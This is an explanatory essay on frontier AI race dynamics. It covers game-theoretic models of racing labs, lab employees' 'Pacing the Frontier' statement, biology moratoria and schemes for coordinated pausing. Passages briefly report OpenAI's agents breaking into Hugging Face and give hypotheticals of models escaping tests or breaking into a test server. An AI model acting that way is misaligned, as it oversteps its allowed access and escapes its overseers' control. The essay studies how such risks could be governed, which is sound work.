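Even a developer that could see everything its rivals did would have two reasons to hurry. Gan (November 2026) tries to measure them separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

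Three identical labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have built. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

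The prize gives each lab a reason to get ahead of the others, although the industry as a whole gains nothing when one lab wins it instead of another. The other reason to hurry is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A lab gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, because the other two thirds of the loss would fall on its rivals.

Gan compares these forces by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, chosen to maximise the three labs' joint payoff, the required reduction is 0.25% a month, which just offsets receiving profits later. The hazard externality adds 0.5% and the contest for the prize adds 7.5%. A racing lab therefore requires about 8.3%, 33 times as much as the common rule.

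| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest remains, no hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality remains, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

(The 37 months come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

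The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the gap. If the hazard externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the gap. The two shares average 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger will accept three times as much danger for any given private gain, including a better chance of the prize.

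The common rule is also much more severe than anything developers have discussed, because spending 0.06% of computing power on capability is close to stopping altogether. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months, the best possible result would be a takeoff that ends at 30 months, with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

In this model, more safety work is a poor substitute for a slower pace. If all three labs raised their safety share to 25%, the risk would fall to 4.1% under a common rule but would still be 53.6% if they raced, partly because racing labs would respond by putting 75% of their computing power into capability. For this reason, Gan does not expect the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed, to slow the race.

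### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based them on its own judgement. Gan then assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, and set the strength of the contest to produce that split. The contest's large role in the results therefore comes partly from this assumption. Gan says the inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates of any lab's capabilities or of the risk.

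If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers it, to 3.8%. The contest then explains 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when Gan removes it second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger force.

In some cases the calibration fails altogether:

- **A low risk at full speed.** Below about 11.8%, the labs would spend more than half their computing power on capability even without a prize, so no contest strength fits the assumption. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk from AI at 5% to 10%. The risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than that, but it need not be above 11.8%.
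- **A short takeoff.** If it lasts less than about 13 months, each month is so dangerous that hurrying through can be safer than lingering, and no contest strength makes 50% a stable choice.
- **Danger that time does little to reduce.** The fit also fails if a 12-month pause at the start would leave the risk above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the hazard comes from having a powerful model and not from building a stronger one.

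The labs can still race even when the fit fails. When Gan keeps the original contest strength and shortens the takeoff to 12 months, the labs spend 95% of their computing power on capability, the most the model allows.

Slowing down is also worthwhile only if safety research makes progress during the delay, as was true for a single developer. Without that progress, a longer takeoff would only add months of exposure, so racing labs would not slow down at all, and a common rule would not require them to.

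### What one lab can achieve alone

Suppose one of Gan's three labs adopts the common rule alone and cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power. Its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

That is still an 18-point reduction, so restraint by one lab does help in the model. But the size of the reduction depends heavily on how Gan adds up the danger. Each lab contributes a third of it, so about 14 of the 18 points come from the lab's own restraint and would remain even if its rivals ignored its example. Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that the danger depends only on the most advanced system, so in their model a firm that slows down while an equally advanced rival races on does not reduce the danger at all.

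The lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and by Gan's formula, its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1%. A short delay has a much smaller effect. If Anthropic's six-week delay pushed back its finish by the same six weeks, its chance in this three-lab contest would fall from 33% to 31%.

Rivals might also speed up when one lab slows. When one of three labs slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps without winning it, and speed up if it is worth less. With four labs, the threshold is eight times what each lab keeps. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth exactly three times what each lab keeps, so with three labs, a small change by one produces no response from the others.

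Open publication works much better in theory. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead of the others. Each lab's research would also move all the labs forward together, and each would bear the full danger its work added. Gan shows that the labs would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule, without enforcement.

Publication is unlikely to work so well in practice. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start, and it can hold back its best results. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out. They reach people who might misuse them too, and nobody can take the findings back. Gan's result is more useful as an explanation of why labs race than as a plan, since labs gain from moving fast when they can keep their leads private.

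### More than two firms, and unequal ones

Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, while there are at least five frontier developers. The number might not matter if every firm could see immediately when another stopped. Their paper, *Racing to Ruin*, notes that each firm could then stop knowing that the others would see it and follow, including the last one, which would have no reason to carry on alone. With delays and doubts, having more firms increases the chance that one keeps going.

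In most of the other models, having more developers makes the outcome worse. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that the industry has a fixed pool of resources and find that dividing it among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. They also find that if the market is large enough, firms will race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

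Pacing is harder to agree on when one firm is ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's version, the leader holds back while the follower races to catch up, so the leader has to give up its lead. With the inputs used earlier and a hazard of 0.10, a leader that has just reached the safety threshold would agree to wait only if its lead were worth less than about two years of full-speed development. With a hazard of 0.06, that limit falls to about four months. A leader that refuses to slow down may therefore be as worried as its followers but have more to lose.

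### Governments as players

Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between states. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states directly and reaches a much bleaker conclusion: a shared catastrophe, however large, deters neither of them.

Suppose two states are racing to deploy a system that has a 50% chance of being safe. The first to deploy wins a prize worth 30 if the system is safe, and deploying reduces its payoff by 10 either way. If the system isn't safe, both states lose 100. The state that deploys first expects 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 100 − 10, or −45. The other state gets no prize but faces the same risk of catastrophe, so it expects −50. Going first is better by 5, and would still be better by 5 if the loss from a catastrophe were 10,000, so each state rushes to deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so.

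The argument works only if somebody is going to deploy anyway. If both states could hold back, each would get 0, and neither would gain by moving first because the first mover would get −45. With that option, the same payoffs make an assurance game. Tan justifies assuming that somebody will deploy by saying that the race has already begun and each side has to expect the other to speed up. That may be true of two governments that cannot observe each other's programmes, but it is less convincing for governments that can see a pause and respond to it.

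Tan also finds that sharing the prize would help. If the second state received a third of the prize, going first would be worse by 5 instead of better by 5. Making the first mover liable for the damage would also work, provided it expected that someone would still be there to collect compensation.

### Disagreement about the danger

All of these calculations assume that the parties face the same hazard and agree on its size. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, gives a simple model of what happens when they do not. If the other side pauses, a party that builds anyway either wins and gains *W*, with probability 1 − *p*, or causes a disaster and loses *D*, with probability *p*. Pausing is worth 0, so the party prefers to pause when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). A party that thinks *D* is nine times *W* will pause if it puts the risk of disaster above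 10%. If it thinks *D* is 99 times *W*, it will pause if it puts the risk above 1%.

Two developers looking at the same evidence can therefore face different games. Suppose one thinks the effective hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model is 0.03 and the other thinks it is 0.10. The less worried developer will race whatever its rival does. The more worried one would pace if its rival did too. Once it understands its rival's view, it will race as well, so an agreement has to satisfy the developer that sees the least danger.

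Disagreement about who is safer can be even worse. If a state in Tan's example believes that its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has 50%, the advantage of going first rises from 5 to 18. If a catastrophe has a payoff of −10,000, the advantage is more than 1,000. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". A developer that is very afraid of AI and thinks its rivals are careless can therefore have more reason to race than one that isn't afraid at all.

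Some developers may deny that there is a shared disaster to avoid. According to the forum post, the heads of most Western frontier developers have publicly acknowledged the risk, and Amodei and Musk have put it at 10% or more. Neither Musk nor Mark Zuckerberg signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, according to the same post. But a missing signature is weak evidence of what someone believes, since Musk gave a high estimate of the risk and still didn't sign.

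A company that believes the hazard is zero has no reason to slow down, and merely suspecting that a rival believes this can keep a company racing. *Racing to Ruin* includes a type of firm that never stops. If each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be this type, both race until disaster strikes, even when neither is. With moderate trust they may stop or race, and with high trust they are very unlikely to race forever.

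The disaster in these models is anything that permanently ends the profits of every firm, so it does not have to be extinction. A company that dismisses talk of extinction may still believe that one serious accident would lead governments to shut down the whole industry, and that belief would give it a reason to care how careful its rivals are.

### Diagnosing a particular race

To work out why a developer isn't slowing down, ask what it would do if it were certain that its rivals would stop.

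| What the developer would do | Likely reason | What could change its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Keep racing | It thinks the danger is smaller than the profit it would give up | A penalty for racing, liability for damage, or a smaller prize for coming first |
| Slow down, if it could see that the others were doing so | It fears that a rival will race in secret | Earlier sight of internal work and promises that depend on each other |
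| Slow down, but only after the others had | It hopes to be the last to stop | A common starting date |
| Slow down, as it would even if they raced | It thinks the danger outweighs its lead | It needs no persuading, but most of the danger may remain until others join |

As in the simpler games, what the developer has given up while its rivals were still moving is better evidence than its answer. But a six-week delay sets a developer back so little in Gan's contest that it doesn't show which row of the table the developer belongs in.

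## Finding out what each party expects and making it known

Developers that would slow down together may keep racing because none of them knows that the others are willing. Telling each of them in private may not help, because each has to predict what the others will do, and that depends on what the others predict. People who will act only if others act need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the others are willing, knows that the others know this, and so on.

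### Two researchers who each feel alone

Suppose Ana and Ben lead training teams at rival labs, and each would ask to postpone the next big training run if the other did the same. They face the same payoffs as in the assurance game described earlier, so each will ask only if they think the other is more than two thirds likely to ask. Some team leaders would never ask, and Ana and Ben each think there is a 50% chance that the other is one of them.

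1. At first neither of them asks, since a 50% chance is too low.
2. A friend tells Ana in confidence that Ben is willing. Ben still sees only a 50% chance that she is, so he will stay quiet. Ana can work this out, so she stays quiet too.
3. Another friend tells Ben in confidence that Ana is willing. Both now know that the other would like to postpone, but neither knows what the other has heard. Each expects the other to stay quiet, and both do.
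4. A speaker at a conference reads out both their views while they are in the room. Each can now expect the other to ask, and asking becomes worthwhile.

The announcement makes a joint request possible but does not guarantee it. If each expected the other to lose courage, both would still stay quiet.

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) tested the idea in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*. Two players could earn more by working together but lost out if only one of them tried. Players tried to work together far more often when a loudspeaker told both about the opportunity than when each heard of it privately.

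Simply learning that one's view is popular can also change behaviour. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that most young married men in their Riyadh sample supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many others did. Of the men who learned the true figure, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others. Unlike Ana and Ben, though, these men did not need anyone else to act with them.

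In September 2026, Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting since the Hugging Face break-in, and that many agreed AI was advancing too fast. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote. That week Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Coxon's posts may have prompted him, but the break-in and pressure from his own staff could have too.

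### What "Pacing the Frontier" made known

The largest attempt to make such views public was *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

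*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on the day of publication and soon reached 1,171. By early August, Willison put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. A copy of the first day's list has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous, so colleagues could not identify them from the list.

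The signatories are a small share of each company's workforce. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduced an estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The last figure is probably too high, because it includes signatories from other parts of Google. These percentages are not a reliable measure of how worried each company's staff are, because signing is easier when the chief executive has signed too, and some people may never have seen the statement. thezvi noted that SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing.

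The signatories' comments show how much they disagree:

- **Whether to slow down now.** David Clyde of OpenAI is afraid of every path he can see that lacks a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet.
- **Whether pacing is wise at all.** Danny Sawyer of Google thinks it could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.
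- **What to do about other countries.** Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Michael Thiessen of Google wants to work with China.
- **What slowing down means.** Grace Atwood of Anthropic wants to move effort into safety without reducing the pace of research.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted developers to start designing those mechanisms before the government got involved. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various labs see that all the others also think "we need to slow this down". The signatories did not jointly say that a slowdown was needed, which is a stronger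 claim than Schulman's "possible need", and nearly all of them worked for four American companies.

thezvi thinks the organisers were right to choose wording that people with very different fears could sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi quotes at length, objects that "address emerging risks" could mean stopping today's models from breaking out of tests or stopping future ones from replacing humanity. Both have a point. Broad wording attracts more signatures, but it makes common knowledge only of the weakest claim that everyone accepts. Coxon was on the July list too, and nobody could have learned from his signature what he would write in September.

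A signature doesn't commit anyone to much. Signatories did not promise to refuse work, report a rival or leave a company that races, and those who commented did so in a personal capacity. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that moment. Others can also cite the signatures for their own purposes. Congressman Gottheimer (2026) backed the petition in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* while calling for "clear, mandatory rules", which the joint request doesn't mention.

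In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a slowdown or pause, while OpenAI said that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. In their replies to the statement, both companies supported work on tools for pacing. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI still wanted the government to lead and that Meta declined to comment.

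### What experts, workers and the public expect

Surveys can reach people who would not sign a petition. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In this method, experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers defined competitive dynamics as a race between developers or states that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely. They defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

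Pew Research Center (2025) put the same questions to experts and the public in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) present the WORKBank database, for which they asked workers about their own tasks. An older survey, cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, asked experts directly about stopping.

| Who answered | When | Question | Answer |
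|---|---|---|---|
| 272 AI experts (Saeri and colleagues) | Late 2025 | How likely are competitive dynamics to cause a catastrophe within five years? | 16.6% with no new safeguards, about 7% with pragmatic ones |
| 5,410 American adults (Pew) | August 2024 | Will AI lead to more or fewer jobs over the next 20 years? | 64% said fewer |
| 1,013 American AI experts (Pew) | August to October 2024 | The same | 39% said fewer |
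| 1,500 American workers (Shao and colleagues) | January to May 2025 | If AI could do this task completely, how much would you want it to? | Favourable for 46.1% of tasks |
| 51 experts (*Coordinated Pausing*) | 2023 or earlier | Should labs pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities"? | 93% agreed |

The experts in the Delphi study thought pragmatic safeguards would more than halve the danger from racing, while reducing the danger from AI's capabilities only from 21.5% to 12%, so they may consider a race easier to restrain than the technology. But Saeri and colleagues caution that their design cannot show this, and each expert could have imagined different safeguards. The experts also answered before the Hugging Face break-in.

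The same experts thought that AI users and the wider public, including employees subject to AI decisions, were the most vulnerable to AI's risks. They assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with those risks to general-purpose AI developers and governments. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had to reverse its AI job cuts in 2025, funded the study. The bank reviewed the study's design but had no influence on the analysis.

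Workers' answers depend heavily on the question. Someone who wants software to fill in their expense reports may still expect AI to cost them their job. Shao and colleagues also asked how much human involvement workers wanted in each task, and in 47 of 104 occupations the most common answer was an equal partnership between worker and AI. An employer that cites the 46.1% figure as consent to replace staff would be misusing it.

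None of these questions shows whether a person would hold back if others did. A more useful survey would ask developers' staff or customers' managers, "Would you support a three-month delay if these named companies joined it?" and "What share of the people taking this survey will say yes?" If 70% say yes but the average guess is 30%, publishing the results could make a delay possible. If 30% say yes but the average guess is 70%, publishing them could end restraint that rested on overestimating others' support.

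### Bringing expectations closer together

Companies can publish their plans for automation. Gizmodo reported that Altman and Pachocki expected AI systems to do perhaps a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Anthropic published its own evidence of AI speeding up AI research in June 2026, and cited it the following month when it backed the employees' statement. Such disclosures gave signatories a public basis for their concern without anyone having to leak information. There is no good evidence that a published plan has made a rival slow down. Published plans would help more if developers named the results that would delay automation and customers named the jobs affected.

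Forecasters can attach conditions to their predictions, such as "if a model can do this by 2028, I would put the risk at 20%". People who disagree about the danger may still agree on what evidence should change their minds, but this agreement can have little effect on their overall views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes eight weeks of discussion among 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about AI. Afterwards, the median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical one. People can also agree on a condition but disagree about what meets it. For example, the 93% who supported a pause might have disagreed about which capabilities were "sufficiently dangerous".

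Joint scenario exercises let people see how others might react before anything real is at stake. In *Intelligence Rising*, players take the roles of governments and AI companies and decide what to build and whether to cooperate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 of these games and reports that players often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them robust. These are the organisers' own observations, and they do not show that anyone behaved differently at work afterwards.

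South Africa's Mont Fleur exercise had more visible consequences. In 1991 and 1992, politicians, business people and trade unionists worked out four possible futures for the country after apartheid. In one of them, a popular government spent heavily and the economy crashed. Participants later said the exercise made future ministers more cautious about spending, including Trevor Manuel, who had taken part. Their account is plausible, but nobody can know what the government would have done without the exercise.

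Deliberative panels give a cross-section of people balanced information, access to experts and time to discuss a question in small groups. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, studied 523 American voters who did this over a long weekend. Compared with a control group, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the issues that had divided them most. This is better evidence of changed opinions than the scenario exercises provide, but those voters could speak without risking their jobs. A panel on automation that includes workers would need to protect them from retaliation, and their employer would have to say beforehand what it would do with the panel's advice. Otherwise, workers may tell managers what they want to hear. Such a panel also has no power to bargain, unlike a union.

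### When making expectations known backfires

A company may overstate its willingness to slow down to get its rivals to wait. OpenAI's endorsement of the employees' statement, as quoted by thezvi, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", which would fit almost any training schedule. In September, Altman said that OpenAI would put off its share sale until 2027, citing safety concerns, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The delay may have hurt the company, but it does not slow the development of its models.

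People are likely to answer more honestly if an outsider collects their answers anonymously, especially staff who fear for their jobs. The outsider can publish the totals for each company without identifying anyone, as long as the groups are large enough. The outsider should also report how many people were asked and how many replied. A list of signatures doesn't show how many people refused to sign, and a survey of those most interested in AI risk may not reflect everyone's views.

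Even an honest forecast can encourage a race. In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have about 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on closing the "missile gap" and expanded American missile programmes soon after taking office. By September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers.

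A developer that hears a rival expects to automate research by 2028 may try to do it in 2027. This is less likely if the rival also publishes how uncertain the date is and what safety results it would need before going ahead, and if other developers believe it would wait for those results.

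## Agreeing on a temporary halt and how it ends

Suppose three developers know that all of them are willing to stop, and they agree to "pause dangerous training". One carries on adjusting an existing model because it thinks the promise covers only new ones. Another stops for a month, decides that its safeguards are good enough and restarts. The third reads about this in the press and restarts the same day, so the halt ends even though nobody has lied.

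The three could have avoided this by agreeing in advance which activity stops, what triggers the halt, what work they do in the meantime, what result lets them resume, and who decides whether they have reached it. For example, they could agree that if any model escaped from a test, all three would stop training models above a certain size. The developer whose model escaped would fix the weakness, and the other two would check their own models for it. An outside evaluator would let everyone restart after running the test 100 times without an escape. They would still have to agree that 100 was enough, because a model that escapes 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests in a row.

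Biologists have been agreeing on halts for much longer than AI developers have.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a much easier method that many laboratories could copy. Scientists who heard about it at a conference that June asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy asked Berg for help.

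In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they lacked in nature. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They asked only for caution with a third kind, putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The halt was therefore narrow, with a named body asked to do the work needed during it and a rough date for reconsidering it. Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had complied, although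 nobody was inspecting laboratories.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Some participants thought the halt had been a mistake and wanted it lifted outright. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, argued for using bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. This offered an alternative to banning the experiments or relying on people to be careful. On the last evening, lawyers explained who might have to pay if somebody fell ill. The next day, all but a few participants agreed to replace the halt with graded containment, in which riskier experiments need stronger barriers. They continued to put off the most dangerous work, such as copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

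The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to sealed laboratories with airlocks (P4), and three levels of biological containment (EK1 to EK3). At EK2, no more than one in 100 million of the weakened bacteria could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. Stronger biological containment could partly replace physical containment, so experiments with primate DNA required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. An institution that broke the rules could lose its NIH funding. The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1979, as evidence accumulated that the work was less dangerous than people had feared.

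The circumstances were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of their leaders knew one another. Most of the laboratories depended on public money, so a funder could turn a voluntary halt into enforceable rules without waiting for a law. Commercial stakes were small, since Boyer and an investor did not found Genentech, the first big company in the field, until April 1976. Biologists who waited seven months risked a rival making a discovery first, but they did not risk losing a business. Berg wrote in 2008 that the method would be harder to repeat in fields where scientists work for companies.

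The organisers also made the task easier by keeping biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended, and their government had recently begun a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. Almost nobody at Asilomar represented the people who lived near the laboratories. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the higher-containment experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months, until a panel of residents had reviewed them. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no public money, although many said they would follow them.

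### Flu viruses and mirror bacteria

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make the virus spread more easily between mammals. They continued to study strains found in nature.

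The pause lasted a year. The researchers had wanted time for governments to discuss the work, and 60 days was far too short for that. In January 2013 they declared the pause over in countries that had settled their rules, and said that researchers with American funding should wait for the US government. Both teams had published their ferret results during the pause, so it delayed further experiments but didn't keep the original findings secret.

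The US government imposed the next pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy for such research. This condition was clear but had no deadline, and the government took until December 2017 to meet it. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them. Because a funder can withhold only its own money, privately funded work could continue.

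Scientists working towards mirror bacteria tried to halt the work before anyone had made them. The molecules in these organisms would be mirror images of those in all known life, and immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They called on scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and on funders not to pay for it, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not real. Work on individual mirror molecules, some of which may make useful drugs, could continue. Adamala had been trying to create a mirror cell herself and gave up.

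The call by Adamala and colleagues for a halt to work on creating mirror bacteria has no end date, and anyone who wants to start has to show that it is safe. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody had to give up a product or a lead. The halt's success so far is therefore weak evidence about what companies would do with a finished AI model. But it suggests that a halt is easiest to agree on before anyone is close to building the technology.

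### From a six-month pause to a trigger

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months while labs and independent experts wrote shared safety protocols. If developers did not act quickly, it asked governments to step in. The letter called for the pause to start immediately, so it named no test result that would trigger it. It also named no result that would end the pause and left unclear who would decide when to end it.

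No developer stopped. Altman publicly rejected the idea, saying it overlooked technical nuances, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026). Musk signed the letter, but he had registered his own AI company that month. Amodei still called the letter premature in September 2026, according to Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026).

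Six months after the letter, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* that developers should stop only when a test gives them a reason to. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and does the same with similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research papers.
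3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, makes it safer and adds controls. The others take corresponding measures where they need to.
5. Developers resume once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett suggest making the threshold for resuming stricter than the one for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. Suppose a model fails because it breaks into a test server in 5 of 100 attempts. With a single threshold, its developer could adjust the model until it succeeded only 4 times, then resume. They also recommend keeping frontier models closed, so that developers can still restrict access to them.

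Two difficult questions remain open: how dangerous a result has to be to trigger a halt, and how similar a rival's model has to be before its developer must stop too. A low threshold would stop the industry repeatedly for little reason, while a high one might miss a dangerous model. Similarity could depend on size, design, training data or computing power, and each developer would favour the measure that exempted its own model.

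The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers.

| Version | Who tells the others | What makes developers comply | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer or others, by making the results public | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The developer whose model failed | A contract with penalties | The developers together |
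| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor's monitoring, under agreements with each developer | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | Investigations and fines | The regulator |

A voluntary pause is the easiest to start, but each developer chooses its own tests, and rivals will probably want to resume before the developer whose model failed its tests. A contract is firmer, but a developer that expects to gain more than the penalty by continuing can pay it and continue. An industry body could also make pausing a condition of membership, so developers would not have to sign a contract with one another. The legal risk depends on how firmly developers commit, according to Lawfare.

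Alaga and Schuett think a mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what would help and what developers might accept. One organisation would apply the same tests to every developer and would know about a failure without relying on the developer to report it. But developers may not want to give a single organisation the power to cost them billions of dollars. If each hired its own auditor, a developer that was behind might welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up. In 2023 only ARC Evals, which has since become METR, seemed able to do the job. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, METR now has access like an employee's at Anthropic. A mutual auditor would also need authority to stop work and to tell rivals why.

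Developers have not adopted this scheme either, so a trigger alone would probably not have made the 2023 letter work.

### The halts of 2026

In June, Anthropic called for an option to pause that developers could coordinate and verify if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage the consequences, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. No such mechanism existed a month later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so each company decided for itself what to stop.

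| Halt | What stopped | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Unclear whether it has ended | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
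| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of that model | Permanently | Nothing, though later models may use the same base |
| Anthropic, next model | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |
| Anthropic, releases | General release of new frontier models | No fixed length | Better detection of misuse |
| Anthropic, waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to make future ones more capable | 14 days for each model | The 14 days running out |

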